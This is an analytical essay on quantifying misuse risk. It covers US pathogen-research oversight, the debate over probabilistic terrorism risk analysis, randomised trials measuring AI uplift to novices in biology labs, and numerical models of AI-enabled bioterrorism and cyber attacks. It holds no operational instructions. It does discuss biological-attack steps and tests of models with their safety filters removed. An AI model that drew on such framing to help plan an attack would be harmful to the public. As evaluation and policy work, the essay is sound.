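Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory worker is accidentally infected once every five years and 1% of these infections lead to an outbreak that escapes control. That makes one escape every 500 years. The public lacks the health checks and isolation rules that laboratory staff have, so suppose that 20% of secret infections of the public would lead to an escape. One such act every 100 years would then cause escapes as often as the accidents. Gryphon estimated the matching frequency at one act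 every 50 to 200 years. Casagrande thought that past thefts and similar incidents were frequent enough, by that standard, for security to deserve as much attention as safety.

Gryphon used categories to assess the risk from published information. The analysts asked whether a result would be useful to an attacker, whether someone had already published a method for achieving it, how simple the method was, and who might have the ability and motive to use it. They concluded that little added risk remained for influenza, because the methods were already public, and that more remained for coronaviruses. This judgement covers only what another paper would add, not the possibility that something else, such as an AI model that explains difficult methods, could make the old papers more dangerous.

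Casagrande said that each part needed its own kind of data and analysis, but did not explain why deliberate misuse got fewer numbers. The likely reason is that evidence about misuse is harder to collect, since analysts can interview the people who handle viruses every day but not future thieves. Gryphon's chart of past malicious acts sorted them only by whether they had one historical case or more than one. Even the data on accidents were poor enough that Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) later published an appeal titled *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk of Laboratory Accidents*.

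### How US policy came to depend on reviewers

Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted quantitative assessment to become a normal step before the government funded an individual experiment. US policy relied on lists and criteria instead. A 2012 policy required funding agencies to look closely at work that involved any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and might have any of seven effects, an approach similar to the Fink report's list. In 2013 the health department also began requiring officials above the funding agency to review certain bird flu experiments, and every proposal had to meet seven criteria.

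The framework that ended the health department's funding pause in December 2017 kept this structure. It covered research reasonably expected to create a pathogen that was "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent", whatever organism the scientists started from. Epstein considers this move from lists to expected properties a significant advance. Reviewers then applied eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic. None of the criteria set a probability above which a project was too dangerous.

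In seven years the health department reviewed four proposals under this framework. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of a third, and rejected the fourth. But in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 who answered the question said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some of them may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition, or most of the relevant research may never have reached the reviewers.

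The wording also allowed a well-known argument at a 2021 Senate hearing, where Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, a senior government scientist, disagreed angrily over whether the government had funded "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan, China. Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it for work that required the special review, and officials had decided that the Wuhan project did not require it. A numerical definition of "highly transmissible" might have narrowed this dispute, but officials would still have had to predict how a virus that did not yet exist would behave in people.

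In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (2020), Inglesby and Lipsitch asked the government to publish its reviews in advance and have senior officials sign off on approvals. The government issued a broader policy in 2024. Epstein criticises it for dropping the requirement that a pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic, which had stopped scientists from building pathogens that would probably never have threatened anyone otherwise.

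In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The 2026 policy that replaced it still relies on experts' judgement.

### The bioterrorism risk assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security, created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, quantified risk much more extensively. Its first bioterrorism risk assessment, in 2006, used event trees like those in the Reactor Safety Study, but added branches for terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to use or which target to attack. Experts supplied a probability for each choice.

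In 2008 the National Research Council reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's method for assessing bioterrorism risk and advised the department not to base decisions on it until it had corrected the method's faults. One of the council's main objections was that the method treated terrorists' choices as random events. Terrorists choose their actions to achieve a goal, so the council said analysts should model those choices as decisions.

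Two specialists who defended the approach, Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, pointed to more than 30 years of probabilistic methods in industrial safety, environmental protection and medicine, though they acknowledged that applying them to terrorism was new and controversial. In 2010 Ezell and four colleagues set out the defence at greater length. They recommended expected losses as a first indicator of terrorism risk, calculated by multiplying three quantities:

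Risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds × consequences

Some risk analysts have argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether it concerns an earthquake, a pump or a terrorist. This follows from Kaplan and Garrick's definition of probability as a degree of belief. An analyst can be 30% confident that a group will choose a certain target, just as an engineer can be 30% confident that a new valve will stick.

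### Why an attacker is unlike a valve

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that an attacker, unlike a valve or other mechanical part, can read a risk assessment and respond to it. Suppose experts publish a ranking of five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who expects strong defences against the top two, and thinks the bottom two are too hard, will choose the third. The ranking is then wrong because the experts published it. Another attacker might choose whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed, in which case even a random ranking would turn out to be right.

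The same problem can occur when the analysis is secret. Suppose a museum has coins worth $10 million in its north building and $8 million in its south building. A break-in succeeds 50% of the time at an unguarded building, 25% if half the guards are there, and 10% if all of them are. In the past, 80% of thieves tried the north building.

An analyst who treats the 80% as fixed will recommend putting every guard in the north building. The expected loss per attempt is then 0.8 × 0.1 × $10 million + 0.2 × 0.5 × $8 million = $1.6 million, the lowest of the three options. But thieves who watch the buildings first will see that the south one is unguarded and all go there, raising the expected loss per attempt to 0.5 × $8 million = $4 million.

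| Where the guards are | Expected loss if thieves choose as before | Expected loss if thieves watch first |
|---|---|---|
| All in the north building | $1.6 million | $4.0 million |
| Half in each | $2.4 million | $2.5 million |
| All in the south building | $4.2 million | $5.0 million |

Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, an approach called robust optimisation. Here that means dividing the guards. If the thieves never adapt, this costs the museum an extra $0.8 million per attempt, but if they do adapt, it saves $1.5 million.

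Attackers may also learn things that the defender can't see. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A defender who expects the attacker to choose B will defend only against B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that they will learn it won't and switch to A. Dividing the defences would save 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for defending only against B.

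Past data can mislead the defender in the same way. Brown and Cox invented a record of two types of attack by skilled and unskilled attackers:

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is easier for both groups. Type A looks about four times as likely to succeed in the bottom row only because most of the skilled attackers chose it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against type A, and if this pushes skilled attackers towards type B, they will succeed more often than before. An AI company could make the same mistake when deciding which safeguard to improve if it counts successful misuse of its model without knowing who was responsible.

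### What survives of the case for numbers

Ezell complained that Brown and Cox had "repackaged" limits that Ezell and colleagues had already described. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied that Ezell had not refuted any of their examples. They also rejected the idea that intelligence analysts could solve the problem by accounting for what the terrorists know. They thought this could be "worse than useless" when the attackers know something that the analysts don't.

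Brown and Cox have the stronger case against giving attackers fixed probabilities. But their own examples are calculations, and they accept that analysts can model an attacker's decisions with decision trees or game trees. Some of their recommendations also depend on how likely the attacker is to adapt. In the museum example, dividing the guards has the lower expected loss only if the chance that thieves watch first is more than about 35%. Someone who knows the local thieves might be able to judge whether it is, which is the kind of probability judgement that Ezell and colleagues defended.

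Brown and Cox doubted that experts could supply such judgements, citing research in which experts' forecasts of political events were slightly worse than random guesses. The Good Judgment Project's trained teams later did much better than chance, but few of the people whose actions they forecast had a reason to prove the forecasts wrong.

Ezell and colleagues also thought that no single method was likely to be enough for assessing terrorism risk. Gryphon's study of hostile acts shows how an assessor can combine qualitative and quantitative methods. The analysts used history and descriptions of security to decide which acts were plausible, and a model to calculate the consequences. They did not settle how attackers would behave, but gave readers a rate against which to judge it. Anyone who thinks that thefts are much rarer than one every 200 years can explain why without disputing the rest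 of the model.

The orchid botanists could do the same. Suppose that publishing their tool would help wardens save ten plants a year, and that each theft removes 40. Publishing does more harm than good only if it leads to more than one theft every four years, so the true rate would have to be over eight times their estimate of 3% a year to change the decision. The wardens could then describe how collectors work and how collectors would respond if patrols moved, and judge whether an error that large is plausible. This would be much harder if the break-even rate were one event in 100,000 years, because neither past cases nor knowledge of the people involved could show whether the true rate was above or below it.

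## Controlled trials of AI assistance and what they say about risk

To calculate the risk of misuse, analysts need to estimate how much AI improves an attacker's chance of success. Researchers can measure part of this with an uplift trial, in which they randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the internet and an AI system, while the other can use only the internet. Because assignment is random, the groups are unlikely to differ much in skill, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI.

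The orchid botanists could run such a trial before releasing their model. Suppose they ask 200 volunteers to find the colony in an old photograph, and 25 of the 100 with the model succeed, compared with 10 of the 100 without it. The uplift is 15 percentage points, or 2.5-fold. They should report both figures, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.25% would also be 2.5-fold.

If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in its favour less than 1% of the time. With the same success rates but only 20 people in each group, that figure would be about 20%. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the figure is below 5%, so the smaller trial would have missed a real effect.

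### Trials of written plans

The first trials of AI and biological weapons tested people's written work rather than their practical ability. RAND assigned 15 teams to plan an attack with or without a language model, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The models dated from the summer of 2023. In a similar study that OpenAI published in early 2024, 100 people wrote answers to five tasks, and 50 of them had help from GPT-4. Experts scored the answers from 0 to 10. The GPT-4 group scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both results are out of date because the models are several generations old.

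Amazon researchers have since run a larger study of written plans, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They decided in advance that uplift would count as "material" only if the difference was both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, experts sometimes rated the AI-assisted plans as highly as expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only in the radiological scenarios.

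They also distinguished between using AI to write a plan and using it to improve an existing one. To test the second use, they had participants write a plan without AI on one day and revise it with AI the next. Nobody revised without AI, so any improvement might come partly from having a second day to think.

### Two trials in real laboratories

A good written plan is little use to someone who can't carry it out, so Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested hands-on work in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They gave a harmless three-day procedure with bacteria to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Everyone had two attempts, and an expert helped those who got stuck.

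On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four with AI and three without it had finished, and a laboratory test confirmed the product for three and two of them, respectively. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap in favor of the AI group at least as large as the one on the first attempt about 26% of the time, and at least as large as the one in finishers after two attempts half the time. The results are compatible with a large benefit from AI or with none.

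Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that significance tests don't suit this kind of research because people and circumstances vary too much. They would rather record where AI helps and where it misleads. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT with video and voice told people to press red buttons that the equipment didn't have. Developers can use such observations to see where a safeguard might work, and ten participants may be enough to collect them. But someone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how large the uplift is, and the number of participants matters for estimating that.

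*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that model parts of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that can't reproduce by itself.

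The researchers gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The 77 people in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

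The trial's main outcome was how many participants completed all three core tasks. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for the individual tasks.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
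| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The AI group's success rate on the core tasks was 0.79 times that of the other group, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI greatly reducing success, having no effect, or more than doubling it. The result surprised the people the Forecasting Research Institute had asked to predict it, whose median forecasts were 27% success with AI and 12% without. Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, at 40% and 30%.

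The low success rates also made the trial less informative. Hong and colleagues chose its size by assuming that about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the other group would finish. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. In the Los Alamos study, by contrast, most people could finish the task without AI, which left little room for improvement.

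Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. These results suggest that the AI models helped somewhat, but they are weaker evidence than the main result would have been, because the researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

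People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI users' opinion of the models fell during the trial, while people without access became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

### How far newer models have overtaken the trials

Four leading models came out during the trial, according to a post by one of its researchers for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for over a year. METR proposes running such a trial about every six months, with cheaper computer tests of each new model in between. This schedule would only work for a model that its developer can still restrict if the next trial reveals a problem.

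In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers gave novices difficult biology questions to answer on a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to 17%, a far clearer benefit than any found in the laboratory. On a virology test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it.

Models have continued to improve on such tests. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model scored about 61% on the same virology test, compared with 21.6% for experts. SecureBio found no distinct jump over OpenAI's previous flagship, but all these models are well ahead of those used in the 2024 studies.

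Whether a better model would help novices in the laboratory depends on why the 2025 models didn't. One explanation is that laboratory work takes practical skill that text can't teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this by reading participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA task. Before the practical work, participants had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely on a computer.

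Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the AI group had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. The original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 12 of the 56, or 21%, completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. If the 12 successes came from the 29, the success rate for the practical part was 41%.

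The 29 may have been more able than the other participants, who wouldn't necessarily have done as well with correct advice. Still, the models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes and gave better answers to badly worded questions. A company therefore can't use the 2025 result as evidence that a current model gives novices little help. It also can't assume that correct advice would be enough for novices to succeed, since more than half of the 29 still failed.

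### Walsh's calculation

In *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, Walsh (2024) tried to use trial results to assess risk. The paper applies a quantitative and a qualitative method to the same problem, which makes it an unusually direct comparison of the two.

The quantitative half starts from Kaplan and Garrick's triplets of scenario, probability and consequence. Walsh divides a biological attack into five steps: having the idea, acquiring what is needed, producing the agent, making it into a weapon and using it. Each scenario is paired with an otherwise identical one in which the attacker also has AI. If the harm is the same in both, the added risk comes entirely from the difference in probability.

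Walsh estimated the probabilities from OpenAI's five written tasks, which roughly match the five steps, and treated an accuracy score of 4 out of 10 as a 40% chance of completing the step. A Monte Carlo simulation drew a score for each step from the participants' results, multiplied the five probabilities, and repeated this 10,000 times. Walsh assumed, purely for illustration, that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people.

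| | Average chance of completing all five steps | Expected deaths per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 0.005 | 500 |
| Internet and AI | 0.017 | 1,700 |

AI appears to add 1,200 expected deaths and to make success 3.4 times as likely. The difference at each step is much less dramatic:

(0.017 / 0.005)^(1/5) = 3.4^(1/5) ≈ 1.28

An average improvement of about 28% per step is enough to produce the whole effect. It would raise the typical score from about 3.5 to 4.4 on OpenAI's scale.

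OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the groups, so the size of any effect is uncertain, and multiplying the effect across steps increases that uncertainty. If the true improvement per step could be anything from zero to 60%, the overall effect could be anything from no change to more than tenfold. Running the simulation more times wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from having tested only 100 people.

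The scores also aren't probabilities. An answer that scores 9 because it omits one essential point may describe a plan that can't work. If an analyst divided the same attack into ten tasks, with the same scores for each, the apparent effect of AI would rise from 3.4-fold to nearly 12-fold. True probabilities would avoid this problem because each smaller step would be more likely to succeed.

Walsh acknowledges that even a perfect plan doesn't guarantee a successful act, and the later laboratory trial shows how much this matters. Its combined estimate was a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, which would compound to 2.9-fold over three independent tasks. But Hong and colleagues estimate only a 1.32-fold improvement for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

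Their results also cast doubt on multiplying the success rates of steps as though the steps were independent. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could start on the virus, so the success rate for the virus task already includes cell growth. Multiplying that rate by the rate for assembling DNA predicts that about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the other group would complete all three tasks, but 5.2% and 6.6% did. Chance may explain some of this difference because so few people finished, but we would also expect it if the same able people tended to succeed at every task. Walsh's simulation drew each step separately, so it left out this dependence.

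### Walsh's ratings

For the qualitative half, Walsh rated the time, money, knowledge and resources an unskilled attacker would need for each step, the safeguards against it, and then the attacker's chance of completing it. The ratings are one person's judgement, offered only as an example.

| Step | Requirements rated "high", out of five | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Having the idea | 0 | High |
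| Acquiring what is needed | 0 | Low |
| Producing the agent | 5 | Low |
| Making it into a weapon | 5 | Low |
| Using it | 3 | Medium |

On these ratings, help with ideas matters least because that step is already easy. AI would be more worrying if it raised one of the "low" steps to "medium" or "high". Suppose "high" means a 90% chance, "medium" 40% and "low" 5%. Even perfect help with the idea would then raise the overall chance by only a ninth, while raising production from "low" to "medium" would multiply it by eight.

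This is hard to see in the quantitative half. When factors are multiplied, a 28% improvement in any one of them has the same effect on the result. OpenAI's scores reflect how well people wrote about each step, and someone may write almost as good an answer about a very hard step as about an easy one.

Ratings such as "medium" hide how small increases compound across steps. Suppose "medium" covers probabilities from a third to two thirds. If AI raised the chance of success at each of five steps from 0.35 to 0.44, every step would still be "medium" and the assessor would report no change, even though the chance of completing the whole chain would have more than tripled.

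It is also unclear how Walsh derived the final column from the requirements. Acquisition has four requirements rated "low" and one rated "medium", yet its chance of success is lower than the last step's, which has three rated "high". There may be a good reason, such as a single safeguard that stops most people, but there is none in the table. The calculation is easier to check, though its inputs are poor.

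Walsh suggests also using qualitative assessment to update the National Academies' 2018 ranking of concerns in synthetic biology. Assessors would identify AI tools that affect each capability and judge what they change under the four original factors. This would reorder the priorities but would not estimate how much the total risk had changed.

Better data could improve the calculation, but checking whether an AI tool can design a more dangerous pathogen would mean making the pathogen, and a small mistake with one could have very large consequences. Walsh argues that nobody should make one just to inform a risk analysis. Assessors will have to rely on judgement or safer substitutes for that part of the problem, and experts may not agree on which substitutes are good enough.

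### From performance to risk

A trial provides evidence about performance, the second of the three stages that Goldstein and Sastry describe. Its designers fix almost everything else that determines the risk. Hong and colleagues recruited novices who worked alone for eight weeks, paid them by the hour and gave them a laboratory. A real attacker might have years, colleagues or a biology degree, but might also give up after a week. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recommends that researchers specify such characteristics, which they often leave unstated, before testing. Even then, a trial can't show how many such people exist or how many of them want to cause harm.

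It also can't show how many would be stopped, because the participants didn't have to obtain their materials or hide what they were doing, and the models they used had no filters. SecureBio found that versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with full safeguards refused every request in one test of dangerous assistance, while a version without safeguards refused none. An unfiltered model's score helps in judging what would happen if the safeguards failed, but assessors still have to estimate how often they fail.

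The harm that would follow from laboratory uplift has to be estimated separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to only double the risk of an outbreak. That estimate rests on their judgement of all the other obstacles combined, which no one has tested.

The orchid trial has the same gap. The botanists had estimated a 30% chance that someone would try to steal orchids this way and a 40% chance that the thief would get away with it. If the trial's success rates apply to thieves, the yearly risk rises from 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 1.2% without the model to 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 3% with it. But if the chance that anyone would try is only 10% without the model and 30% with it, the risk starts at 0.4%, and the release adds 2.6 percentage points instead of 1.8. If the wardens respond to the release with extra patrols that cut the thief's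 chance of getting away to 10%, the risk with the model is 0.75%, below the original 1.2%. The trial result is the same in all three cases, so to choose between them the botanists need a risk model that includes how many people would try and why, and evidence for it from outside the trial.

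## Numerical models of AI misuse

In 2025 researchers published two detailed models that combine AI test results with estimates of how many people would try to cause harm. One covers biological attacks and the other cyber attacks.

### Righetti's six parameters

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the yearly chance that someone acting alone or in a very small group would start an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. The report, from the research organisation GovAI, doesn't model larger groups, governments or other kinds of attack. Its model has six parameters:

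1. The number of people with a given education and enough money
2. The share of them who could do the laboratory work
3. The share of those who would also get past the practical obstacles outside the laboratory
4. The share of those who would try in a given year
5. The chance that an attack turns into an epidemic
6. The number of deaths if it does

Multiplying the first five factors gives the expected number of epidemics a year, which at such low values is almost the same as the probability of at least one epidemic in a year. Multiplying that number by the sixth factor gives the expected deaths a year. Righetti does this separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else, then adds the results.

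Righetti considers the evidence good for the number of people and the number of deaths, but poor for laboratory success, attempts and escalation into an epidemic. The estimate for attempts relied heavily on judgement. Experts and forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave estimates for people with bachelor's degrees ranging from about 0.01 to 100 attempts per million people a year. Righetti suspected that some had misread the question, compared the crime with others such as attempts to assassinate US presidents, and chose 0.03.

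Righetti then uses the model to estimate how the risk would change if future AI passed two tests. In one, a randomised trial shows that AI enables an extra 10% of people with bachelor's degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory. In the other, a panel of judges rates attack plans written with AI as satisfactory. If nobody added safeguards, Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% (90% interval: 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%).

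### Redoing the calculation

Anyone can check these results against the central values in the report's summary table.

| | Biology doctorates | Bachelor's degrees | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work, now and with AI | 20%, 40% | 1%, 11% | 0.1%, 1% |
| Would get past the other obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts per million capable people a year, now and with AI | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.01, 0.02 |
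| Attacks per year, now and with AI | 0.0060, 0.0121 | 0.0020, 0.0436 | 0.0007, 0.0132 |

The last row is the product of the others. Its values add up to 0.0087 attacks a year now and 0.0688 with AI. Righetti assumes that 20% of attacks become epidemics, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.17% now and 1.4% with AI.

The summary table labels the third parameter as the share of people who would be caught or otherwise stopped. The body of the report instead uses it as the share who succeed, and gives people with doctorates the higher figure because they should find the obstacles easier. Following the label gives a yearly chance of 0.17% at baseline and 2.4% with AI. The baseline figure is right by coincidence, so checking it alone wouldn't reveal the mistake. The report also gives three different values for people without doctorates: 50% in the text, 26% in some tables and 33% in the summary.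 With AI, these produce yearly chances of 2.0%, 1.1% and 1.4%.

In the table, people with doctorates account for about 70% of the risk now, while people with bachelor's degrees account for about 63% of it with AI. The number of capable people rises elevenfold in Righetti's simulation, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the extra people belong to groups that are less likely to try.

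Most of the increase comes from assumptions that the laboratory trial would not test. Each row in the next table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Change to the central values | Yearly chance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17% |
| Laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% for people with bachelor's degrees | 0.57% |
| Laboratory success also rises for the other two groups | 0.81% |
| People without doctorates become twice as likely to try | 1.4% |

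The trial would measure only the first of these changes. Righetti added the last one because people may be more willing to attempt something they expect to work. That is plausible, but no experiment supports it, and this change accounts for almost half of the total increase. By contrast, passing the test of written plans does not change the calculation. Righetti assumes that AI's help with the practical obstacles would roughly cancel out the lower ability of the extra people who got that far.

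Even the measured change would be uncertain. Righetti describes a trial with 100 participants. If 5 of the 50 people with the newest AI succeeded and none of the other 50 did, the true improvement could be from about 1 to 21 percentage points. Righetti also assumes that a second group of researchers would replicate the result, which would reduce the uncertainty.

### Medians, averages and overlapping intervals

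The central values multiply to 1.4%, but Righetti reports 1.0% because the reported figure is the median from a Monte Carlo simulation in which most of the ranges are lopsided. For example, a quantity that is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100 has a median of 10 but an average of 37.

Righetti's central values mix averages and medians, so multiplying them gives neither the average nor the median of the product. The figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, for instance, is close to the average for a range of 0.1 to 10 million, whose median would be about 1 million. Multiplying averages gives the average of the product if the quantities are independent. Multiplying medians gives the median of the product only for some distributions, and adding the medians of three groups doesn't generally give the median of the total.

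This matters more for deaths than for probabilities. Righetti reports that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures are also medians, although "expected" normally means the average. If the simulated results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the ranges given in the report, the averages would be about 8,000 and 58,000. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year rather than 12,000. Righetti reminded reviewers that most of the expected damage may come from extreme cases, which have little effect on a median.

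The intervals for the yearly chance with and without AI overlap between 0.15% and 1.4%. Both calculations use the same uncertain figures, so the overlap doesn't suggest that AI had no effect, as it might in a trial. If 2% of attacks became epidemics, rather than 20%, both results would be a tenth as large and the risk with AI would still be about seven times the baseline. The proper comparison is the difference between the two scenarios, which Righetti puts at about 1 percentage point, with an interval from 0.1 to 10.

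That interval excludes zero because Righetti's scenario raises several parameters, lowers none, and holds the rest fixed. The model can therefore only produce an increase, so an interval above zero isn't evidence that AI increases the risk.

### Eleven reviewers

Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters to put their own estimates into the model. They then gave overall estimates, which could differ from the model's results. Their medians were 0.1% a year now (interval 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with AI (0.1% to 3.3%), somewhat lower than Righetti's.

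This agreement is weaker support than it appears. The reviewers wrote down quick first guesses after an introductory section, but they read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, apparently with the figures included, before giving their main estimates. Righetti acknowledges that this may have anchored their estimates to those figures. They could also revise their answers after seeing the group's results.

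The Forecasting Research Institute's survey is a better check, since its respondents hadn't seen Righetti's estimates. Their median for the baseline was 0.3%, and Righetti says he chose 0.15% without knowing this. But the survey covered every human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, including those caused by laboratory accidents. Righetti also used its answers to help set individual parameters, so the two estimates aren't fully independent.

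The medians also hide large differences between reviewers, some of whose ranges for the same parameter didn't overlap at all. Righetti's estimate of deaths rises sevenfold with AI, but the median specialist's rises only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. A company estimating how much harm its model might add would get very different results from the two, even though both put the risk with AI at around 1%.

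### SaferAI's method for cyber attacks

SaferAI, the organisation behind Touzet and colleagues' review of other industries, published a more general method in December 2025. As Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, it has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success.
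3. Estimate these factors without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if AI reached a given score.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation to get a range for the yearly damage.

As an invented example, suppose 100 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly damage is $20 million. If AI raises the number of gangs and the number of attempts per gang by 20% each, the success rate from 2% to 3%, and the damage per success by 10%, the total more than doubles to about $47.5 million, although no single factor has doubled.

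*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. It uses the benchmarks Cybench, which consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which consists of 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. For each factor, estimators considered a series of increasingly difficult tasks. They estimated, for example, how many attackers there would be if an AI could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

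The researchers then compared the baseline with the best AI available in October 2025, which solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks, and with an AI that could reliably solve them all. The estimated damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the first AI, and much higher still with the second. None of the four factors was consistently the main cause of the increase, and AI didn't consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones.

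The increases in seven of the nine scenarios don't show how common such increases are, because SaferAI included only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The largest increase from the AI of 2025 was in phishing, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, a gap that Murray and colleagues acknowledge. Estimators had to guess from an AI's performance on hacking puzzles how well it would write fraudulent messages.

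### Nine experts and a simulated panel

SaferAI invited 43 security experts to supply estimates, and nine accepted. They worked on only one scenario, in which criminals attack small companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until someone pays. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty, and gave a range and a reason for each estimate. The experts then discussed their answers online and estimated again.

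The experts agreed more closely about probabilities than about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may reflect real uncertainty, but it may also occur because quantities have no upper limit, while probabilities can't exceed 100%. Some answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert, apparently overlooking the baseline, estimated that a factor would be a third of its baseline value with AI. Another gave the same figure for every level of difficulty.

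The nine scenarios required thousands of estimates, far more than the panel could make. SaferAI therefore had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security experts with different backgrounds. In the ransomware scenario, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, and the human estimates gave a far larger increase in total damage, in places more than ten times as large.

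The results for the other eight scenarios come mainly from the language model, with one human expert checking for implausible values. Murray and colleagues think these results may be too low. Their view assumes that the nine experts were closer to the truth, which nobody has shown.

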